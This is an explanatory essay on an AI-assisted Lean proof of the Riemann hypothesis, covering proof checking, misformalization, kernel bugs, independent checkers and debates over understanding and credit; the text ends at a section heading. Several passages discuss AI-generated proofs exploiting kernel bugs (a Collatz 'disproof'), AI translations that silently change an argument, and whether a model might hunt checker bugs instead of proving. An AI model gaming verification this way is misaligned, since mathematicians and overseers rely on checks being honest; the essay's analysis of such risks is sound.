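Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) reports that a prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge chose not to publish it. A referee who read 20 pages a day would need about 34 years to finish. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib declared the proof correct within about a day, although nobody had read it. Whether they were justified depends on what a proof assistant checks and what it leaves for people to check.

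### From a script to a proof term

In most programming languages every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and a program that puts text where a number belongs will not run. Lean also treats mathematical statements as types, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If someone applies this function to a proof of A, the kernel works out that the result is a proof of B, but it rejects a proof that applies the function to a proof of C, because the types do not match. The kernel checks even a very deep theorem by making a huge number of comparisons like this one.

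Leonardo de Moura, who created the Lean system, uses odd numbers as an example in his slides about it, *Lean*. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, a user gives Lean the number k = 1 and evidence that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If the user offers k = 2 instead, Lean's kernel rejects the proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

A general theorem, such as that the square of any odd number is odd, takes a little more work. A person or an AI system writes a short script of commands called tactics:

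1. The first takes an arbitrary odd number n, together with its k.
2. The next replaces n by 2k + 1.
3. The third proposes 2k² + 2k as the number that will show n² to be odd.
4. The last calls an automatic routine to confirm the algebra, (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

Running the script produces a proof term, an object that contains every step the script left out. The kernel checks only the proof term. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes this as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes". It doesn't matter whether a tactic is clever, badly written or generated by a language model, as long as the kernel rejects any bad term it produces.

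Every proof term rests on the rules of Lean's logic and on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Roughly, the first of the three standard axioms makes equivalent statements equal, the second allows choosing one element from any collection that has some, and the third allows mathematicians to treat different objects as the same when a suitable rule relates them. Lean's logic is a type theory, but most mathematicians learned set theory as their foundation. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reassures them by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that showed how to translate each system into a version of the other. The translation needs extra axioms about very large infinite sets in one direction.

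A kernel checks a proof without relying on the author's reputation. Referees do rely on it, and may let a known expert skip a routine step, partly because the expert would be embarrassed to get it wrong. As Buzzard told Fortune (2026) in July, language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler, and a model has no reputation to lose. A kernel rejects filler regardless of who or what wrote it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as Lean's answer to a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no researcher can personally verify every result their work depends on. Strangers can therefore divide up a project and use each other's theorems without first finding out who is competent.

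Anonymous strangers can also be dishonest, however, and Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, allows for this. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious attempts to trick the user or exploit bugs. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. The blue tick marks that the editor shows beside a finished theorem are enough to check an honest proof, but a malicious one requires much more checking.

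### What people still have to trust

Someone who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it is relying on five things:

- The formal statement, including every definition it uses, has to mean what mathematicians take it to mean.
- The axioms have to be consistent, and the proof must not have added any of its own. Lean allows users to write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and records each use as an extra axiom.
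- The kernel has to apply the rules correctly.
- The build, which turns source code into proof terms, must not have interfered with the statement, the library or the kernel. This is a real concern, because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while it compiles.
- The hardware has to have computed correctly.

Software and repeated checks can deal with most of this list. A single command prints the axioms a theorem depends on. For the build, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the suspect proof inside a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof terms to a plain data file that cannot run anything. It then checks that the proved theorem matches the one in the trusted file and passes the exported proof to one or more kernels. To guard against faulty hardware,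 people can repeat the process on other machines.

No program can settle the first item, whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because the file doesn't contain that intention.

### When Lean proves the wrong statement

Lean accepts a proof that n − (n + 1) + 1 = 1 for every natural number n (in Lean, 0, 1, 2 and so on). In ordinary arithmetic the answer is 0. If n is 5, then 5 − 6 is −1, and adding 1 gives 0. But in Lean, subtracting one natural number from another has to produce a natural number, so by convention any result that would be negative becomes 0. Lean therefore computes 5 − 6 as 0, and adding 1 gives 1.

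The kernel is correct here, because the theorem is true of the operation that Lean's minus sign denotes for natural numbers, which differs from ordinary subtraction. If the author had declared n to be an integer, the minus sign in the same formula would have meant ordinary subtraction, and Lean would have accepted 0 and rejected 1. A formalization that uses natural numbers where the paper needs negative numbers can therefore produce a valid proof of a different statement from the one in the paper.

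Buzzard gives another example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena Project blog. He writes two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. His version uses "natural numbers" and so allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because Lean accepts any well-formed statement, true or false.

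People soon notice a misformalization like this one, because nobody can prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. For instance, if a definition is so strict that no object satisfies it, every theorem about such objects is true and has a trivial proof, which Lean accepts without warning.

An expert can spot the error in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. Mathlib does not yet contain everything needed to state the Hodge conjecture, one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, and Buzzard reports that a recent attempt to state it needed over 10,000 additional lines. AxiomMath has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of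 AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that AxiomMath's system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point, because a faulty definition that left a group off the list would make the theorem false and unprovable. But the theorem could still be provable if a definition were too broad.

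Sometimes the Lean code correctly states a theorem, but not the paper's main one. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that come with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. Still, the number of papers with Lean code overstates how many main theorems Lean has checked.

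The formal proof can also differ from the prose proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof OpenAI announced in September does not correspond to the written argument. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean only has to produce code that compiles and ends with the right theorem. It can change the argument without saying so, perhaps because the original step was wrong. Lean then verifies the theorem but not the written proof that people will read for its ideas.

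Bastounis and colleagues also prove that removing the ambiguity from mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether a computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. Because that result concerns a translator that must never fail on any possible text, it gives little indication of how often the translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong. Their worked examples of mistranslation are more informative. Other researchers have trained models to score how well a formal statement matches its source. Such a score may save reviewers some time, according to *From Solvers to Research*, but it cannot establish that the statement and its source mean the same thing.

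### Bugs in the kernel and around it

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. The worst kind is a soundness bug, which lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Once that happens, it can accept a proof of anything, because everything follows from a contradiction. For years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean, but AI models have since become good at finding them.

A release of Lean on 22 July 2026 fixed a flaw that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that an attacker could exploit the flaw only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect anyone who used comparator.

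On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker. But the disproof relied on a bug and proved nothing.

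Two programs by different people failed on the same file because of two unrelated bugs, according to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The shared failure was therefore weaker evidence against independent checking than it first seemed. The kernel left one part of the proof unexamined. Nanoda examined that part, but a different flaw let this particular content through. Nanoda's flaw was already public and had just been fixed, so the disproof worked only against a copy that was about a week old. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. The Lean developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

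*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) criticises the practice of storing proof terms. Lawrence Paulson created Isabelle, in which a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the trusted rules can create, so nobody needs to store proof terms. He compared storing them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare does not start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

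His point about the burden is fair, since the exported Riemann proof takes up 62 gigabytes. The Collatz episode seems weaker support for his other point, because an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught the error. Stored proof terms also let people with different kernels check the same file without running any of the author's code, which became important in November.

Flaws outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean's editor displaying tick marks beside a few nonsensical lines. The flaw was in a function that cuts pieces out of text and had nothing to do with the rules of logic. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

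These discoveries raised the question of whether an AI system told to prove something difficult might look for a bug instead. Breitner (2026) calls this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche*. He had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, though he had seen publicity stunts designed to give that impression.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

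Lean's developers first responded to the bugs by encouraging more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena tests whether these accept valid proofs and reject invalid ones, and by December it covered 36 checkers. But tests catch only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, wanted a checker with a proof that it would never accept a false statement.

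Breitner's first design for a proof checker made it justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a large part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it. His later checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers every check it will make. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision.

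The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a body of definitions and theorems, one can interpret all of it in set theory so that every theorem is true. A false statement like 0 = 1 has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept it. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker. It also addresses the worry some people had that Lean's logic itself might contain a contradiction, provided that set theory does not.

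Without its correctness proof, con-leche would be of doubtful value as a check on AI-written mathematics. Claude wrote the checker and also helped to write the Riemann proof, so the same blind spot might affect both. With the correctness proof, nobody has to trust Claude's programming, only that con-leche's correctness theorem is stated correctly and that Lean's official kernel was right to accept the theorem's proof. The official kernel could have another bug, but that would make the con-leche proof wrong only if the proof depended on the bug.

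The remaining risk was a bug in Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche's Lean code into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A compiler bug could now make both programs give a wrong verdict only if it occurred in two unrelated compilers.

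### Checking the Riemann proof

Buzzard published his post about Lean code on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement. It sets out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly an AI-generated one. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as their criteria for the Riemann proof and published their answers on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

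The first criterion is that the formal statement matches the informal one. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because its definition was already in Mathlib and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. The definition is that every complex number s where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann already knew about the easy zeros at the negative even numbers. The definition leaves out 1 because the function has no finite value there, but Lean has to assign it one, just as it does for 5 − 6. Anyone who knows the subject can compare this line with a textbook, but they also have to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

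The second is that the code compiles, which can be hard to check. In September, Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code and asked Buzzard to look at the result. He ran the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, but his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

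The Riemann proof was even larger, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled it on the day of the announcement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the copy of Mathlib they used was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, so a random hardware fault is very unlikely to have produced it.

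The third criterion is that the code proves the theorem as stated. A file somewhere in the 17 million lines could change what a familiar name or symbol means, so that the last line only appears to be about the Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, members of the community wrote the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a feature of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same statement. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

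The fourth is that the proof does not exploit a bug in the kernel. This mattered more than usual, because the proof was written for Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the flaw that Trail of Bits had reported. Most of the independent checks therefore used the exported file, which contains no code that could run. These were the results by the evening of 20 November:

| Checker | Who wrote it | Result |
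|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | Lean developers | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Breitner | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Lean developers | Still running |

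The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean release neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one construction in it. A newer version of con-leche supported that construction, and the community's statement lists con-ron among the checkers that later accepted the proof.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude had a part in the proof, one of the checkers and some of the testing. The most useful results are those that do not depend on Claude, including Nanoda's and the compilations by people around the world. Lean4lean is less independent than it looks, because part of it is a translation of the official kernel, and it had the same bug in July.

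The community's statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that this run was still unfinished the following morning. So was the last stage of comparator's run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. The discrepancy doesn't matter much for the verdict, because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately and other checkers had accepted the export. By then, a consequence of the theorem, an inequality about the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, had passed a complete comparator run.

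### Proofs that exist only in prose

More than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with no Lean code. A person or an AI model has to read the arguments in these papers to find any errors.

Human referees were already short of time before 2026. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers of First Proof, says that a model can write a paper that looks convincing, and a reader may need a long time to find out whether it is wrong. Experts can often put a weak human paper aside after a page because they notice clumsy writing or misused terms, but fluent AI prose lacks these signs.

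Longer proofs are harder to check, and mach

ine-generated proofs are getting longer. In May, Castelvecchi put the limit for models at three or four pages. Thang Luong of Google said the company's internal models could already do better, but could not yet reach a hundred pages. By October a model had written the 199-page proof of the 7/8 theorem. Referees have missed errors before. The flaw in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem went unnoticed for eleven years, and the twelve referees of the Kepler conjecture found no errors in a proof that later needed hundreds of small corrections.

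Many mathematicians now use language models to look for errors in both their own papers and AI-generated ones. Liam Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto feed ChatGPT's solutions back to it to find mistakes, and repeat this until it reports that the proof looks correct. Google's Aletheia has a separate component for checking. These methods take little effort and find real mistakes, but Castelvecchi reports that the models still miss many errors and flag some that do not exist. Repeating the check with the same model also leaves in place any errors that the model cannot detect.

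By mid-November, OpenAI's release had lost three papers, none of which had a Lean version, to a sign error (a plus where there should have been a minus, or the reverse). A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but Lean's kernel would reject it because the two sides of the equation no longer match. Three papers out of roughly 400 without Lean code is less than 1%, but the true rate is still unknown, because this counts only errors found within five weeks in papers that few people had read closely.

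Experts reading a prose paper can usually tell what the theorem claims, but they have to check the argument for errors. When a proof is written in Lean, the argument is almost certainly valid, so referees need to check only that the statement and its definitions express the intended theorem, rather than check the whole paper. As recently as May, Luong said that only a handful of problems could be formalized, because Lean's libraries covered too little mathematics. The work required has fallen very quickly since then. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human labour, while Anthropic's system produced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

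### Can anyone be certain?

The Association for Human Mathematics wants research to be free from dependence on AI models and their owners. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, it objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being understood the proof or could take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could "confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct". The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a day later that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

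Taken literally, both can be right. The communities' certificate depends on three assumptions: set theory is consistent, no bug affects every checker at once, and Mathlib's definition means what experts think it means. None of these is absolutely certain. But nearly all of modern mathematics relies on the first. The second could fail only if programs by different people contained unrelated mistakes that all let through the same false proof, and one of these programs comes with a proof that it cannot make such a mistake. The definition in the third is short, and many people have read it. In a remark to Scientific American that Maier quotes, Sutherland put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at "approximately zero".

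If this proof falls short of "full certainty", ordinary refereed proofs fall further short, since usually only two or three people read them, once, without checking every step. The association's objection is stronger if certainty means the personal kind that comes from following an argument oneself. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, defends a version of this view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and does not consider himself to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Tymoczko made a similar complaint about the four colour theorem in 1979.

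Friedman is right that running a checker is not the same as following a proof. But mathematicians routinely cite theorems whose proofs they have not read, and this is also an appeal to authority. Lean's authority is unusually easy to test. Anyone who can rent a computer with 50 gigabytes of memory can download Sutherland's files and run con-leche on them in a few minutes, and anyone who distrusts the existing checkers can write another.

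On the narrow question of whether the Riemann hypothesis has a correct proof, the certificate is therefore much better supported than the association's doubt. Not every theorem with Lean code deserves the same confidence. Experts had vetted the one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis before any AI system proved it, whereas somebody still has to read 5,600 lines of definitions for the classification of finite simple groups.

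## Is a correct proof enough if nobody understands it?

In the days after Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians had strong reasons to believe the Riemann hypothesis but almost no idea why it is true. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Earlier computer proofs had not left mathematicians in this position, because people had devised their strategies.

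### What Alpöge released

Alpöge, who used an internal model, released only a short note and the Lean code. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge withheld the prose version because he considered it a "massive unreadable travesty". According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. One defines the propositions, and the other proves them by citing theorems from the other files.

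He also admitted in the note that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He wrote that Claude, not he, was the expert in some parts. He promised to learn the argument, speak about it and write it up properly.

A footnote in Alpöge's note gave the length of the unreleased prose as 250,000 pages, and news outlets repeated the figure. On 23 November he posted on X that it had been a joke, and Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge had expected mathematicians to see the humour, according to 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026). The larger figure still appeared on 4 December in a picture caption in Forshaw (2026), *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Even 60,000 pages would take a referee about eight years at 20 pages a day.

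Neither number is a good measure of the argument. Alpöge said he had been trying to make the text long, and guessed that most of its content was unnecessary. By the end of November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 of the original length. This is fewer lines than Hales's team needed for the Kepler conjecture, though line counts in different proof assistants are only loosely comparable.

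AI-assisted proofs can be readable. Mathematicians have begun to call the work of explaining, simplifying, teaching and reusing a result after its first proof "digestion". On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how digested they were. The most digested was a readable paper showing that the smooth flow of a frictionless fluid can break down in finite time. The new solution to the Navier–Stokes problem ranked second, because experts could recognize its strategy but it still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof ranked last because it existed only in Lean. Alpöge was an author of all three, so the difference between them is partly due to time and effort.

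### Does it count as a proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof has to be something mathematicians can share and understand, for two main reasons. An intelligible proof contains ideas that experts can discuss and reuse. It also lets readers believe the result without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle any mathematician can check the proof alone.

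Another proof that appeared on 20 November shows that intelligibility doesn't guarantee correctness. Alessandro Masullo had worked on the Riemann hypothesis without AI for more than a decade, and released a 940-page proof early because of Anthropic's announcement. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) preferred it to "proprietary tech that just plopped out something inscrutable", and noted that it had been holding up under review. About ninety people and their AI coding agents then formalized Masullo's argument in Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which means Masullo had assumed what he set out to prove.

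De Toffoli and Duede's view is compatible with this case, in which the readable proof was wrong and the unreadable one was right, because they accept that people make mistakes and rely on a community to find them in public. The ninety could find the fatal step because Masullo had written an argument that people could follow. But they used Lean and AI to find it, and did so within days, which suggests that the public process De Toffoli and Duede value now works best when it includes machine checking.

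Tao takes a more practical approach in his August essay, where he suggests that a result should stay unpublished unless its authors can show that they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it.

Alpöge could hardly have passed this test on 20 November, given what he admitted about his understanding of the mathematics. He might pass it a few months later without changing a line of code. "Incomplete" in Tao's sense therefore describes what people know much more than it describes the proof's logic. To pass, a speaker needs to know which steps are hard, which are new and how they fit together, but doesn't need to have read every line. An author could perhaps learn a polished talk from an AI system, but would still have to answer experts' questions.

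Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of the word "proof". If mathematicians called Alpöge's code a certificate and kept "proof" for an argument that an expert can follow, Tao, De Toffoli, Duede and Alpöge could agree that the theorem had a certificate, that nobody fully understood it yet, and that somebody should explain it. The choice of word doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the zeta function, but it matters to journals and prize committees because they reward proofs.

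Mathematicians would still disagree about the value of a correct proof that nobody understands. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes what people gain from understanding a proof. They can see which parts matter most to the argument, which are new and which are routine, and so judge whether the method might work on other problems. They also gain confidence in the proof, because an argument with a clear strategy can usually survive a local error such as a misplaced sign. Checking the proof in Lean makes this last benefit mostly unnecessary but does not provide the others.

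Weatherall and Wolfson, a philosopher and a mathematician at the University of California, Irvine, go further. They think a proof has value because of what it does for the people who work with it, and conclude that generating correct proofs "is not, in itself, a contribution to mathematics". They reject the common view that an ordinary proof is good because somebody could turn it into a formal one. On their account, logicians designed formal systems to fit the arguments mathematicians already accepted, and the informal argument justifies belief while the formal version only tracks it.

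That is a plausible account of nearly all mathematics before 2026, but it doesn't fit the Riemann proof well, because for a while the formal proof was the only reason anyone had to consider the theorem settled. The conclusion about contributions also seems too strong, because a certificate is useful even when nobody understands it.

### Using a theorem without understanding its proof

Yates points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". These results depend only on the truth of the hypothesis, so anyone can now drop that condition without reading any of Alpöge's code.

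The proof also covers a broader hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that contain information about patterns such as the primes that end in 7. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if this broader hypothesis was true. The proof makes his guarantee unconditional. The practical gain is small, because people already had good tests, including a slower one from 2002 with an unconditional guarantee.

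Some conditional theorems depend on more than Alpöge proved. For a prime p, the repeating cycle in the decimal expansion of 1/p is at most p − 1 digits long. The prime 7 reaches this maximum, since 1/7 repeats every six digits. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that infinitely many primes reach it, assuming a broader hypothesis about number systems larger than the ordinary fractions. Alpöge's theorem doesn't cover that hypothesis, though he expects his method to reach it. By the end of November AxiomMath had extended the method to whole families of these number systems, so far assuming three published theorems.

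This extension counts against the view that an unread proof cannot move a subject forward. An AI company had reused the method within ten days, while most number theorists were still trying to find out what it was.

The blogger Tasmin Chu saw less of a change. In *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*, Chu (2026) wrote that people were in some sense where they had been the day before, "pretty sure the Riemann hypothesis is true" but unable to prove it. This underrates the certificate, because most experts were also fairly sure of Erdős's unit distance conjecture until May, and it was false. But Chu was right that people understood no more than before, at least on that day, and asked how much understanding would ever reach mathematicians outside the AI companies.

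### Long proofs by people

People have also written proofs that hardly anyone has read in full. The classification of finite simple groups takes up well over 10,000 journal pages, by about a hundred authors. Its organizers announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, and other mathematicians relied on it from then on. But it had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with more than 1,200 additional pages. Anyone who won't accept the Riemann proof because nobody has read all of it should not have accepted the classification either, and had more reason not to, because no program had checked it.

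The classification was better understood than the Riemann proof, however. Each part had an author who could answer questions about it, and specialists knew the overall plan. On 20 November, there may have been nobody who could answer questions about some steps of the Riemann proof. It seems to matter most that each part has somebody who can explain it. That standard is much easier to meet than having one person read everything, and readers can meet it gradually by dividing up the proof.

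Even good ideas may be wasted if a proof is too unpleasant to read. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument for what became Abel's theorem on equations of the fifth degree, which Abel proved in only six pages in 1824. Ruffini's argument had a gap, but it came close to a proof, and mathematicians mostly ignored it.

### What readers have found in the proof

Alpöge says his proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov was working on an easier version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the number of points on certain curves in finite number systems where arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. André Weil had already proved this version using much harder methods.

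To show that the curve cannot have too many points, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every one of them. He also made it vanish to high order, which means many of its derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a zero of order 10 ten times. If it vanishes to order 10 at every point on the curve, the curve has at most ten points.

This is hard to use for ordinary prime numbers because finding a high-order zero would require something like differentiating whole numbers, and nobody knew a good way to do that. Alpöge and Claude imitated a high-order zero with theta lifts, a standard construction that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Their proof uses a chain of about √x lifts for a sum over the primes up to x, so a sum up to a trillion needs around a million. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length and expected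 it to astonish other mathematicians.

Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. In outline, the proof has three steps:

1. The theta lifts and other tools from number theory show that certain weighted sums over the primes never exceed their expected value by much more than √x. This holds throughout some long stretches of numbers, such as everything from a million to a billion, and there are such stretches as far out as anyone likes.
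2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the middle line, these sums would have to break that limit somewhere in the stretches. So it has no such zero.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the middle line, so there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. The other two are fairly well understood, and in Naskręcki's project Lean checked them separately, with the first step as an assumption. That part of the outline is therefore as reliable as the proof. The first step has been read at its source as part of the project, but only some of its pieces have been checked one by one, so readers currently know less about it than about the other two.

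It is unclear whether the first step contains a new idea or is mostly a great deal of labour. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador uses an automatic analysis to map how widely the argument draws on different fields. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue and writes that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large body of results and conjectures that links number theory to highly symmetrical functions.

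Zador recalls that in March Tao expected such a problem to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Combining Stepanov's method with long chains of theta lifts looks like such a connection. An expert can state the central idea in a sentence, so the comparison with brute force seems premature, though mathematicians still have to find out how much of the rest of the argument is necessary. Alpöge thinks real difficulty in a proof is a sign that mathematicians lack the right concepts.

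### Can AI write the explanation?

AI systems have already written several explanations of the Riemann proof, under human direction. McBurnett lists a 265-page exposition that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had Claude, Codex and Gemini write, followed by a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account. tamnd's book *The Riemann Handbook* presents a Lean version as ordinary mathematics. These explanations appeared much faster than mathematicians digested earlier long proofs.

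AI exposition has so far been poor. In October, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote about a senior colleague who tried to read one of OpenAI's papers on a favourite problem (shared by theHigherGeometer, 2026). He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Tao and the First Proof referees both complain that AI systems dwell on routine steps and hurry past the interesting ones. Alpöge found an extreme case in his own unreleased text, where the first theorem began by explaining that a number different from 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2.

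Better models may well stop doing this, but Tao also worries that they could then write too smoothly. In a proof written by a person, the hard parts usually leave traces that show readers where to slow down, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a sudden change of notation. An AI system that polishes everything equally removes these traces along with the typing errors, which makes the proof easy to read but hard to learn from. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later he sought them out.

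Even if Tao is an unusual reader and many students simply gave up on papers like Bourgain's, his point about difficulty doesn't depend on bad writing. An author can say openly which parts are hard. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) thinks that whoever proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Naskręcki's atlas does some of this by marking "where the difficulty lives", and Adriazola's account identifies the steps taken on trust. An AI system can add such notes when asked, but it may be less reliable at judging what people will find difficult.

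Lean has not checked any of the explanatory prose. Lean versions sometimes depart from the written argument they are supposed to follow, and prose can also depart from the code when a model turns 17 million lines of it into 73 pages. The theorem would still be true, but readers might learn an argument that doesn't work. Linking each paragraph to the code, as Naskręcki does, makes such mistakes easier to find.

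People can also judge an explanation by what its readers can do afterwards. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, wants mathematicians to define what makes a good "motivated explanation", and to value new ones much as they have valued new proofs. No one has yet tested systematically whether mathematicians learn as much from AI-written accounts as from human ones. But experts have started to explain the Riemann proof to each other. On 1 December, only eleven days after the announcement, the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about it in Cambridge to an audience of hundreds that nearly overflowed the mathematics department's main lecture theatre (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). His talk doesn't satisfy Tao's rule, because he was not an author of the proof.

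## Who gets the credit when a machine finds the proof?

Jack Thorne lectured in Cambridge on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but he had neither found the proof nor announced it. Alpöge announced it, and he says that Claude did much of the work of finding it. Mathematicians' customs for giving credit assume that the same few people find a proof, announce it, answer for its mistakes and explain it to everyone else.

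### How credit has worked

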